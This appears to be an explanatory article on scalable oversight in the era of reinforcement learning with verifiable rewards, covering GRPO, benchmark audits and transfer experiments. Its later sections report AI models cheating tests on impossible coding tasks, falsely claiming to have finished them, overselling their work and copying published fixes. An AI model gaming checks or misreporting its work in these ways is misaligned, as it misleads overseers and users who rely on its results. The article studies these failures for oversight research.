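# Scalable oversight in the era of reasoning models and verifiable rewards, 2024–2026

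## How outcome-based training changed the oversight problem

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that develops methods for accurately supervising AI systems on tasks that supervisors cannot reliably or cheaply check unaided. Supervision means any signal used to steer a model in training or grade it afterwards, such as a label, a numerical reward or a written criticism. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, wanted these methods to keep working after models reach broadly human-level performance, including when a model has knowledge that its overseers lack or acts to mislead them.

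The worry grew out of how developers train chat assistants such as ChatGPT. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those ratings, and training pushes the assistant towards answers with high predicted ratings. This works as long as the raters can tell good answers from bad ones. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of an assistant that produces a million lines of complicated code. No rater could reliably say whether the code follows the user's intentions or is safe to run. A rater can still score it, and training will use that score even if it is wrong.

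By early 2024, researchers had proposed several ways to help the human rater or do without one. In debate, a model argues both for and against an answer, and a human judge decides between the arguments. With model-written critiques, a model learns to point out flaws in another model's output, so the human only has to confirm flaws rather than find them. In weak-to-strong training, a strong model trains on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will generalise past their errors without a better supervisor.

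### Testing a method when nobody has the answers

All of these proposals were hard to evaluate in practice. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) points out that the tasks that call for scalable oversight are, by definition, hard for people to evaluate. People therefore also struggle to tell whether an oversight method has worked. Using another language model as the evaluator does not solve the problem, because that model may have hidden biases or a stronger model may exploit it.

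Sandwiching, an experimental design that Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021, avoids this problem by using tasks where somebody does have the answers. The model must already do better than ordinary people at the task but worse than specialists. The ordinary people try to get reliable work out of the model without the specialists' help, and the specialists then grade the result. In Cotra's illustration, people without medical training try to get sound medical advice from a language model trained on a lot of medical research and a lot of outdated or debunked material, among other text. Clinicians then grade the advice.

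Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified trial in which multiple-choice questions with known answers replaced the specialists, and participants could only chat with the model. With its help, they scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model alone and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The trial was small (five people per task, 100 questions each), and the team excluded one person from each group for performing too well. On a set of specialised exam questions, the excluded person scored 84% unaided, higher than both the model and the other four participants, who scored 57%. So in 2022 it took some care to find people who performed worse than the model. As models improve, specialists who still outperform them become harder to find.

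The usual score for such experiments is the performance gap recovered (PGR), which Burns and colleagues introduced. It is the share of the distance between a baseline and the best achievable performance that a method closes:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{method} - \text{baseline}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{baseline}}$$

Suppose the baseline is 60% accuracy, the ceiling is 80%, and the method reaches 75%. It closes 15 of the 20 points, so the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means no improvement on the baseline, and 1 means the method reaches the ceiling. PGR doesn't show how wide the gap was. Closing three quarters of a one-point gap also gives 0.75, and a difference that small may be noise.

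Weak-to-strong experiments measure how much of the gap between the weak supervisor's accuracy and the strong model's accuracy after training on true labels is recovered by training the strong model on the weak supervisor's labels. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it typically recovered about half of this gap on standard language tasks, and nearly 80% with an extra training term that favoured confident predictions. Recovery was poor on the task closest to RLHF, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer. Jan Leike, who had worked on these experiments at OpenAI, took that as some evidence that RLHF will not scale, but acknowledged that human raters differ from small models and that he was arguing by analogy.

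In the same talk, *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) named two established ways of measuring progress and said that neither would last. One is sandwiching, which stops working when no better expert can be hired. The other is checking outcomes by running code or performing an experiment. He objected that many questions have no good outcome test, such as whether an agent harmed someone during a long task. That is a fair objection to using outcomes for evaluation, but they turned out to be an effective training signal on tasks that do have such tests.

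### Letting a program supply the reward

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the human rater with a program that scores each output, and training pushes the model towards outputs that pass. *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling*, a chapter of Lambert's textbook on RLHF, gives two examples. In the first, the model is asked for the sum of all primes below 20 and writes its final answer inside a marked box. A line of code extracts the number and compares it with 77. In the second, the model writes a function that computes Fibonacci numbers, and three unit tests (short programs with known right answers) check the function's output for the inputs 0, 1 and 10.

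A reasoning model does not give the answer straight away. It first writes a chain of thought, text in which it works through the problem and which can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. A round of training then goes like this:

1. The current model writes a group of answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
2. The program checks the final result of each answer and returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
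3. The training algorithm compares each reward with the group's average. The rescaled difference is that answer's advantage.
4. The algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that the tokens of answers with a positive advantage become more probable, and those of answers with a negative advantage less so.

The third step comes from Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Earlier methods trained a second model, often as large as the first, to estimate how well an answer was likely to do. GRPO takes the group's average as the yardstick instead. For rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ the advantage of answer $i$ is

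$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Say the model writes eight answers and three pass. The mean reward is 3/8, or 0.375. The standard deviation, with division by the group size as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) spells it out, is $\sqrt{0.375 \times 0.625}$, about 0.484. Each passing answer gets (1 − 0.375)/0.484, about +1.29, and each failing one gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484, about −0.77. The three positive advantages and the five negative ones cancel out. How hard the algorithm pushes depends on how rare success was:

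| Answers that pass, out of 8 | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantage of a pass | Advantage of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.484 | +1.29 | −0.77 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | 0 or 1 | 0 | no signal | no signal |

In the last row every reward equals the mean, so the algorithm favors no answer over another. (*Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes the algorithm with a small constant added to the standard deviation, which prevents division by zero.) The method therefore needs questions that the model gets right only some of the time. To keep each adjustment modest, the algorithm limits the gain from changing a token's probability in one round and penalizes drift from a reference copy of the model.

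No human judgement enters this loop, because people wrote the questions, answer keys and tests beforehand and nobody has to look at an answer after that. The program doesn't score the reasoning, but training still reinforces it, because every token of an answer receives the same advantage. If one of the three passing answers contains a wrong step that happened not to spoil the result, that step also receives an advantage of +1.29.

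An outcome reward scores only the final result, while a process reward scores the steps that led to it. *DeepSeekMath* describes GRPO for both. In the process version, a reward model grades each step of the solution, and a token's advantage is the sum of the normalised grades from its own step to the end. This assigns credit more precisely, but it requires something that can judge individual steps, which an answer key cannot do.

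An outcome reward is also only as good as its check. Reward hacking means scoring well on the reward signal without doing what its designers wanted it to measure. For example, a function that merely stored the right outputs for 0, 1 and 10 would pass all three Fibonacci tests above and earn the full reward. Lambert considers models robust to this kind of over-optimisation in mathematics and code, where most training set-ups do without a learned reward model. That seems right for mathematics with a single numerical answer, but for code it depends heavily on the tests.

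### From o1 to DeepSeek-R1

The public first saw what this style of training could do in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reported that o1, with one attempt per problem, solved an average of 74% of the problems on the 2024 AIME, a hard American mathematics exam for secondary-school students. GPT-4o, the company's earlier general-purpose model, solved 12%. Accuracy rose with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent on each question. OpenAI did not describe the reward, though Lambert counts o1 and DeepSeek-R1 as the first successful deployments of this type of training. OpenAI also reported seeing "interesting instances of reward hacking" in its safety tests.

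In November 2024, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues published *Tülu 3*, an open recipe for turning a raw language model into an assistant. They named its last stage "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" because the model earns a reward only if a program verifies its output as correct. They had planned to say "ground truth rewards", but changed the name because a unit test can verify a program even when many different programs would be right. The gains were modest. On their largest model, the last stage raised the score on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 59.9 to 67.3, while one coding score fell from 97.2 to 95.9.

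In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a reasoning model with open weights and described its training in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). The company first trained an experimental model, R1-Zero, by applying reinforcement learning directly after general pre-training, with no human-written solutions to imitate. The reward gave equal weight to a correct final answer and to putting the reasoning between the required tags. At each of 10,400 steps the model wrote 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million graded answers in total. Its AIME accuracy rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

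The checker only partly explains this. The base model had already seen a lot of mathematics and code, and some of the web pages in its training data contained answers written by OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the base model's ability to produce plausible candidate solutions to that exposure, with reinforcement learning then picking out the good ones. Still, nobody had to rate those candidates, and collecting five million careful human ratings of competition mathematics would have been infeasible.

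When DeepSeek developed its R1-Zero experiment into the released model, R1, it reintroduced judgement through learned reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. It also added a reward for keeping the chain of thought in one language, because R1-Zero's was hard to read. The harmlessness model graded the reasoning as well as the answer, so R1's reasoning was scored during training, unlike R1-Zero's. DeepSeek used no learned reward model on reasoning tasks, having found such models open to reward hacking in large-scale training. It used the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps could lead to reward hacking there too.

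*DeepSeek-R1* draws the bold conclusion from this that reinforcement learning could in time solve any task a verifier can evaluate, however complex the task is for people. It gives writing as an example of a task where a dependable reward is hard to build. The result was awkward for scalable oversight because difficult mathematics and code had been standard examples of work that would become too hard for human raters to judge, and much of it turned out not to need them.

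OpenAI has since deprecated o1, and developers now apply the same algorithm, GRPO, to fuzzy tasks, which have no clear success criteria or answer key. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) used it to train Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, to write 1,000-word plans for the first experiment in an alignment research project. Direct training on expert grades raised the model's score by 18 points. The grades came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, which stood in for a human expert who would not have had time to grade the tens of thousands of samples or more that such training takes. If a program can supply the reward for mathematics and code, what is human or AI-assisted judgement still needed for, and can anyone supply enough of it?

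## Verifiable, fuzzy and hard-to-supervise tasks

When a program can't check an answer, people have to, and how well they can do it varies widely from task to task. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though nobody can write down a rule for it, but specialists may argue for years over what an experiment proves.

In his 2024 talk, Leike discussed fuzzy tasks, which may have no single correct answer, such as deciding which of two chatbot responses is less offensive. He contrasted crisp and fuzzy tasks in a post that November, and *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, refined the distinction. A crisp task has clear success criteria, and experts reliably agree on whether an answer meets them. A fuzzy task lacks such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree. Most tasks fall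 between the two. Some fuzzy tasks are also hard to supervise, meaning that people's judgements of whether an output is correct are systematically flawed.

The LessWrong post *Benchmarking real work* uses "fuzzy" more broadly, for any task that is hard to evaluate for any reason. That definition doesn't separate work that people judge slowly from work that they judge wrongly, which is the distinction that matters most here.

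"Verifiable" overlaps with "crisp" but means something narrower. For reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program must be able to score the answers, and some questions with clear answers are far too slow to settle. Wei, in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives the example of a new diet: anyone can propose eating only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it benefits people in general would take years. Wei lists five properties that make a task easy to train on:

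- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
- Checking one solution takes seconds.
- A checker can handle many solutions at once.
- The check tracks the quality of the solution closely.
- The check can rank solutions as well as pass or fail them.

The first of these is about how clear-cut the right answer is, the next two are about the resources that checking takes, and the fourth is about whether the checker should be trusted. A task can do well on some and badly on others, and people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. Competition mathematics, for example, is easy to check because someone has already written the answer key.

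### Slow judgement and wrong judgement

Ye and Benton study fuzzy tasks on which experts judge well but can only judge a few outputs, because few people have the skill or because a full evaluation takes too long. One of their two tasks was writing 1,000-word short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 in the expert's place. When it graded the same piece several times, its scores typically varied by 4 to 5 points out of 100. That is noise, and there is a simple cure for it. Write a grade as

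$$g_i = q + b + \varepsilon_i$$

where $q$ is the quality the grade should measure, $b$ is the grader's bias and $\varepsilon_i$ is random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. Averaging $n$ independent gradings shrinks the noise to $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. If $\sigma$ is 5 points, 25 gradings bring it down to 1. The bias stays exactly where it was, however many gradings one pays for.

GRPO, the training algorithm described above, compares each answer with the group's average, so a bias in grading does harm only if it favours some answers over others. Suppose a sound research plan deserves 70 points and a flawed but polished one deserves 60, and the graders add 15 points for polish. The plans then score 70 and 75. In a group of these two, the flawed plan gets an advantage of +1 and the sound one −1, the reverse of what they deserve. Adding more graders with the same weakness would only make the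 wrong result more certain.

A shortage of expert time and a flaw in expert judgement call for different remedies. The LessWrong post *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks* objects to lumping all such tasks together, and a commenter on it predicts that AI will automate those that are merely expensive to verify much sooner than the others. That seems likely, since developers can buy some good labels for these tasks and try to make do with a limited number.

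Agreement among experts does not show that they are right, because they may share a mistake. Researchers at Anthropic faced a version of this problem when they built TASTE, a set of 92 paired comparisons between proposals for AI safety research. Experienced researchers often disagreed about which proposal was better, so the team looked for cases on which they agreed. The team estimates that human researchers match the resulting labels 77% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Selecting for agreement deals with noise about as well as one could hope, but it cannot show that the preferred proposals would have led to better research.

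Detecting a shared error requires knowing the truth from another source. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two. The first is a task that specialists judge easily and other people judge badly, as in the sandwiching design. How hard a task is to supervise therefore depends on the supervisor's training. The second is a research project that ended after the model's training data did, so the experimenters know the outcome but the model does not. This seems more promising for errors that specialists share, though projects that people managed to finish may be easier to judge than the ones that matter.

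### Four tasks on the spectrum

Bowkis and colleagues class recognising a bus as a fuzzy task that is easy to supervise. The example is awkward because people agree very reliably about what counts as a bus. There is no exact rule for recognising one, but training doesn't need a rule. If people label the pictures beforehand, a program can compare the model's answers with the labels, which makes the task verifiable in practice.

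They also count writing as easy to supervise, while Ye and Benton describe short stories as highly subjective and hard to verify. I think measuring how long supervision takes would resolve any apparent conflict between these views.

Direct training on the expert's grades took up to about 100,000 samples. At 1,000 words each, that is 100 million words, which would take more than three working years to read at 250 words a minute, not counting the time spent grading. It is also unclear what would count as a systematic error here. If the aim is a story that readers enjoy, their judgment defines success, so they can hardly all be wrong about it.

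A program can check a formal proof, written in a language such as Lean, step by step, but a prose proof needs a mathematician to check it. Bowkis and colleagues list proving a mathematical result as a crisp task, which fits formal proofs much better than prose ones. Competent mathematicians with enough time will usually agree on whether a prose proof holds, but checking it can take a long time, and Bowkis and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which models wrote compelling but false proofs. Even with a formal proof, the program confirms only that the formal statement follows, so a person still has to confirm that this statement is the theorem the mathematician had in mind.

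Deciding what an experiment implies is the clearest case of a hard-to-supervise task. Suppose researchers build a small model with a deliberate flaw and learn to detect it. They must then judge how much this tells them about whether a much more capable model is scheming, that is, covertly pursuing a goal of its own. No answer key exists, and deploying the capable model to find out could be disastrous. Bowkis and colleagues use an example from physics to argue that experts can collectively misjudge such questions. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted the luminiferous aether, a medium that light waves supposedly travelled through, until the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 forced them to give it up. One episode is weak evidence for a general claim about human judgement, and in this one experiments eventually corrected the error. Bowkis and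 colleagues reply that alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct their errors this way, and they base their case against relying on automated research on that risk.

Leike, in *Alignment is not solved* (2025), argues that researchers have already made progress measurable in several areas of alignment research, for example with performance gap recovered (PGR) in weak-to-strong training. He also concedes that his team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, despite working on them for a good part of 2025. A metric like PGR makes an experiment's result clear, but researchers still have to decide what a high PGR between two models implies about people supervising a model that outperforms them, and that question is as fuzzy as the one they started with.

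### When the checker is wrong

Programs can have systematic flaws too. The best evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems that OpenAI published in August 2024. Each problem comes from a resolved issue report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model is given the report and the code from before the fix, and writes a change. It passes if the change passes all the hidden tests, which check both the fix and whether the rest of the code still works. OpenAI chose the 500 problems after three software engineers had independently reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

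OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second look at 138 of them, which the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4%:

- In 35.5% of the problems, the tests were too narrow and demanded details of implementation that a correct solution need not have. One test imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appears nowhere in the problem description, so valid solutions without it failed at once.
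- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things the description never asked for. In one case the original fix had dealt with three separate issues, and the model saw the description of only one.
- The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

OpenAI chose problems that a strong model struggled with, so 59.4% is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. But at least 82 of the 500 problems, or 16.4%, are flawed, even if the 362 it didn't choose are all sound. If nobody could legitimately solve those 82, the highest legitimate score would be 83.6%. The best reported score had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months.

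Some models passed flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. For one problem, the tests required a parameter that the description did not explicitly ask for. The model's chain of thought shows it recalling the parameter from a later version of the software, so the tests were rewarding memory of the published fix.

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too. In OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. A review by AI agents, with a researcher making the final decision, judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the whole set), and human engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. An independent audit described in a comment on *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* estimated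 that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. This lower figure may not conflict with OpenAI's, because OpenAI also counted tasks whose tests were too lenient. The engineers identified these low-coverage tests, which let incomplete fixes pass, as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

How much would errors like these matter in training? Let $\alpha$ be the probability that a wrong answer passes and $\beta$ the probability that a right answer fails. The average reward for a right answer is then $1-\beta$, the average for a wrong one is $\alpha$, and the difference between them is

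$$(1-\beta) - \alpha = 1 - \alpha - \beta$$

With both error rates at 10%, right answers still earn 0.8 more than wrong ones on average. Random errors therefore weaken the signal but don't reverse it, as long as the two rates add up to less than 1. The errors in these audits are not random, though. On the `get_annotation` problem, all eight answers in a group might fail, and the model would learn nothing from them. If one answer happened to use the right name, it would get an advantage of +2.65. A lenient test does more harm, because it always gives an incomplete fix the same reward as a complete one.

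Both audits cover test sets, and the rates in training data could be higher or lower. But these were prominent public benchmarks, and experts had already reviewed the first. The far larger collections of problems used for training are probably not much cleaner.

### How often models exploit a checker

The evaluation organisation METR reported reward hacking by frontier models in June 2025. Bowkis and colleagues cite its report alongside two newer figures: Claude Opus 4.7 tries to cheat the tests on impossible coding tasks 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely claims to have completed such a task in 29% of samples. Cheating is easy to count on impossible tasks because no honest solution can pass, so any pass must come from a trick.

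The first figure comes from Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes about a model's capabilities and risks. *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, reproduces the results for five Claude models. Anthropic ran the test once as it stood and once with a system prompt, a set of standing instructions, that told the model not to hack:

| Model | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Fall in percentage points |
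|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% | 32.5 |
| Opus 4.5 | 45% | 25% | 20 |
| Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% | 17.5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 27.5% | 12.5 |
| Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% | 7.5 |

All ten rates are multiples of 2.5%, which would fit 40 attempts per condition. If that guess is right, the gap between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and means very little. The fall from 45% to 12.5% for Opus 4.7 is harder to put down to chance, and it suggests that users can avoid much of the cheating by asking the model not to cheat. Asking didn't help with Opus 4.6 on impossible tasks that involved operating a computer through its screen. It cheated in 24.0% of cases without such an instruction and 31.6% with one, according to the summary of Anthropic's Mythos Preview card in *Reward Hacking*.

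The GPT-5.5 figure measures how often the model lied about having finished an impossible programming task set by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator. *OpenAI's latest model GPT-5.5 tops leaderboards* gives the rate for the previous model, GPT-5.4, as 7%. The 29% and the 45% are not comparable because they measure different behaviors. A false report is arguably the worse of the two for oversight, since it misleads the person who might have caught a faulty test.

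Neither rate measures how often models misbehave in ordinary use, where most tasks have a solution. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that the later GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to in about 0.25% of real coding tasks from OpenAI employees. That category covers more than cheating and leaves out milder cases. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* argues from experience that models often oversell their work or claim to have finished when they haven't, mostly on larger and more difficult tasks. If so, an average over everyday coding tasks understates the problem in the work that people find hardest to check.

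Cheating also distorts measurements of AI progress. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks models, had dropped SWE-Bench Pro before OpenAI's audit because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. METR estimates the length of software task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is either 11 hours or 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating.

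## Whether verifiable rewards made scalable oversight more or less urgent

People draw opposite conclusions from the success of verifiable rewards. One argument says that scalable oversight now matters less:

1. Developers can train the most valuable capabilities with automatic checkers.
2. The skill a model gains this way carries over to fuzzy tasks.
3. Checkers reward what people actually want.
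4. Human judgement is therefore a smaller bottleneck than it used to be.

The other says that the need for it will arrive earlier:

1. Research on making models more capable is largely crisp and research on aligning them largely fuzzy, so checkable training speeds up capabilities more than alignment.
2. Models therefore start doing work that their supervisors can't judge sooner than they otherwise would.
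3. Outcome rewards leave the reasoning behind that work unsupervised.
4. Developers therefore need good oversight earlier, with less time to work it out.

Verifiable rewards could have both reduced how much of AI training needs human judgement and made the remaining need pressing sooner.

### What checkers can train

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, made the optimistic case in Dwarkesh Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026). He said performance on a wide variety of reinforcement learning tasks, not only mathematics contests, rises with the logarithm of training time, so each doubling of that time adds about the same improvement. He expected models to do software engineering end to end within one or two years.

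Code is clearly valuable, and tests can score much of it. But Patel objected that software engineers also write memos about where a project should go. Amodei thought this belonged to running a company, though he agreed that design documents are part of the job, and no unit test can score those. A commentary on the interview, *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, argues that more work is verifiable than one might think once the necessary parts of each task are counted. This helps more with software than with Amodei's own examples of hard-to-verify work: planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, and writing a novel. At least the first two are among the most valuable kinds of work.

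Audits of SWE-bench found broken tasks, which showed that the assumption that checkers reward what people want already fails for some code. The optimistic argument therefore depends heavily on skill carrying over from tasks that can be checked automatically to tasks that can't.

### Amodei's claim about generalisation

Amodei bases his claim on early language models. As he recalls it, GPT-1 learned from a narrow body of literary text, mostly fan fiction, and got little better at predicting other kinds of text. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the web and picked up abilities nobody had set out to teach. For example, given a list of house sizes and prices, it could continue the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression. Reinforcement learning started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and is now spreading to many other tasks. Amodei expects this broader training to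 have the same effect, in which case models could learn to write novels without a checker for novels, as long as the checkable tasks are varied enough.

He also said that Anthropic already sees "substantial generalization from things that verify to things that don't", but gave no measurements. He put 90% on AI reaching what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre within ten years. His remaining doubt was about this generalisation, because models could master everything verifiable and many of those skills could generalise, but not far enough.

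An experiment in which training on mathematics alone fails to improve writing doesn't refute him, because he expects narrow training to generalise poorly. But the comparison with GPT-2 has a weakness. GPT-2's web text included essays, stories and arguments, so it covered most of what people later wanted from the model, while a collection of checkable tasks leaves out the uncheckable ones, however large it grows.

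### Experiments on transfer

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, evaluated more than 20 open-weight reasoning models and then ran a controlled experiment. They compared two ways of training Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems: reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct answers, and supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitated a larger model's worked solutions. Reinforcement learning raised the average mathematics score from 27.7 to 53.8 and the average on four benchmarks that they class as non-reasoning from 45.7 to 53.2. Fine-tuning lowered the non-reasoning average to 21.1 or 29.0, depending on the style of the solutions.

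So reinforcement learning on mathematics did not damage the model's other abilities, which is useful to know. How much it improved them is less clear. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index:

$$\text{TI} = 100 \times \frac{\text{average relative gain outside mathematics}}{\text{average relative gain in mathematics}}$$

A relative gain is the increase in a score divided by the base model's score. The index for non-reasoning tasks is 29.3, almost entirely because of CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. The CoQA score rose from 10.0 to 28.2, a relative gain of 182%, while the other three scores rose by 9%, 1% and 14%. Without CoQA, the index drops to about 4.6. A capable base model that scores only 10 on such a test may be giving answers in the wrong format, so some of the gain could come from correcting the format.

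A more basic limitation is that Huan and colleagues scored all of these benchmarks for accuracy, so even the non-reasoning tasks had right answers. They therefore tested whether skill carries over from one subject to another, not from checkable tasks to tasks without clear right answers.

Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, came closer by including open-ended conversation. They trained copies of a smaller base model, Qwen3-4B-Base, with the same algorithm and 5,000 prompts each, and varied only the source of the prompts and the kind of reward. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a reference, or from a reward model that was trained on human preferences and was not given a reference answer. They tested conversation with AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, which measure how often a judge model prefers the trained model's response to a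 fixed competitor's.

| Training prompts | Reward | MATH500 | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | None | 71.6 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics | Checker | 79.8 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
| Questions from many subjects | Checker | 77.6 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics | Reward model | 78.8 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Questions from many subjects | Reward model | 78.6 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat | Reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

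Training on mathematics with a checker improved conversation a lot. If we take the chat-trained model as the ceiling, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is (29.9 − 4.3)/(61.2 − 4.3), or 0.45, on AlpacaEval 2 and 0.71 on Arena-Hard. With a base model twice the size, the figures are 0.43 and 0.59. Among these experiments, these results best support Amodei's claim, although training directly on chat achieved considerably more.

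I'd be careful with the exact sizes. A base model hasn't been trained as an assistant, so some of the improvement may come from learning to answer requests in an orderly way, which almost any such training would teach. The scores also depend on the judge. When Yin and colleagues replaced their judge with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 29.9 to 8.9 for mathematics training and from 61.2 to 21.9 for chat training. Chat training still scored higher, but the gap shrank from 31 points to 13.

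The experiment is also a small test of Amodei's idea about breadth. Moving from mathematics to checkable questions from many subjects raised the AlpacaEval 2 score by only 5 points. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained on 46 times as many of these questions, scored 30.3, about the same as the model trained on mathematics alone. These results are only weak evidence against his idea, because a large developer's training tasks vary far more than short questions with a single answer, and Yin and colleagues left out extended reasoning and long agentic tasks.

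The transfer from chat to mathematics is more surprising. Chat training with a reward model nearly matched mathematics training on MATH500 but scored lower on the harder AIME problems, 11.7 to 14.3. A learned model of human preferences could apparently produce most of the improvement that came from checking answers against a key. But training on as few as 1,000 chat prompts brought the MATH500 score to 76.4, which suggests that this training mostly drew out ability the base model already had. Results could differ in much longer training runs, where a model has to learn something new.

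Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, found a similar gap. Their models wrote a chain of thought before responding, and a reward model scored the response. These models beat reasoning models trained on mathematics by 10 to 25 points on average in chat and creative writing. The comparison isn't controlled, because the mathematics-trained models came from other teams and used different training data.

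In their controlled comparison, models trained from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an average chat score of 44.0 with a chain of thought and 35.8 without. Leike's team made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, and in *Alignment is not solved* his best guess at the reason is that the fuzzy tasks for which his team has labels don't benefit from reasoning. Chat does seem to benefit, so the guess can't hold for fuzzy tasks in general, though people also find chat much easier to judge than research.

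### The reply from Bowkis and colleagues

In response to Amodei's claim, Bowkis and colleagues note that models perform well on some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, but that people can judge writing reliably. Developers can therefore train models on it, or on something close to it, using human feedback or a model's criticism of its own work. Bowkis and colleagues think this explains the good writing better than transfer from mathematics and code does.

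The results from Yin and colleagues fit this reply, since training directly on chat produced about twice the score that training on mathematics did. But they also suggest that the reply isn't the whole explanation, because mathematics training improved conversation without any feedback on conversation.

The more serious difficulty is that researchers can measure transfer to a task only if they can judge how well the model does it. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will learn to design an experiment that reveals whether a model is being honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the model could predict their results perfectly and still design bad experiments, and nobody would be able to tell. All the experiments above measured transfer to tasks that someone could grade, which developers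 could have trained on directly. They don't show what happens on tasks where human judgement is systematically wrong.

### What the olympiad results add

In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a secondary-school contest with six problems that require written proofs. Each company's model solved five of them in ordinary language, without a formal proof checker. OpenAI's Alexander Wei wrote in his announcement, reproduced in the LessWrong thread *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal*, that progress on such proofs meant going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards".

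In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *OpenAI's IMO Team on Why Models Are Finally Solving Elite-Level Math*, he said that improvement on hard-to-verify tasks was the early sign that had excited the team. His colleague Noam Brown said that OpenAI had used the techniques in other systems or planned to. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* reports a stronger statement from OpenAI's Tworek, who said that the same reinforcement learning system had produced the olympiad result, a close second place in a programming contest and the company's new general agent. The team told Scientific American, in *Can Writing Math Proofs Teach AI to Reason Like Humans?*, that it hoped the methods would apply beyond mathematics.

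Google DeepMind (2025) described new reinforcement learning techniques that use data on multi-step reasoning and theorem proving. It also gave its model a collection of good solutions and some general hints. According to The Decoder, a DeepMind researcher later said that a version without the olympiad material reached the same score.

A commenter on the LessWrong thread objected that proofs aren't hard to verify, because in principle one can translate them into a formal language and have a program check them. The commenter suggested that the new technique might work only because of this, and doubted that the model had reached this level without any training on proofs. Another commenter replied that "hard-to-verify" just meant substantially harder than comparing two numbers, and cited Brown's remark that experts take hours to grade a proof.

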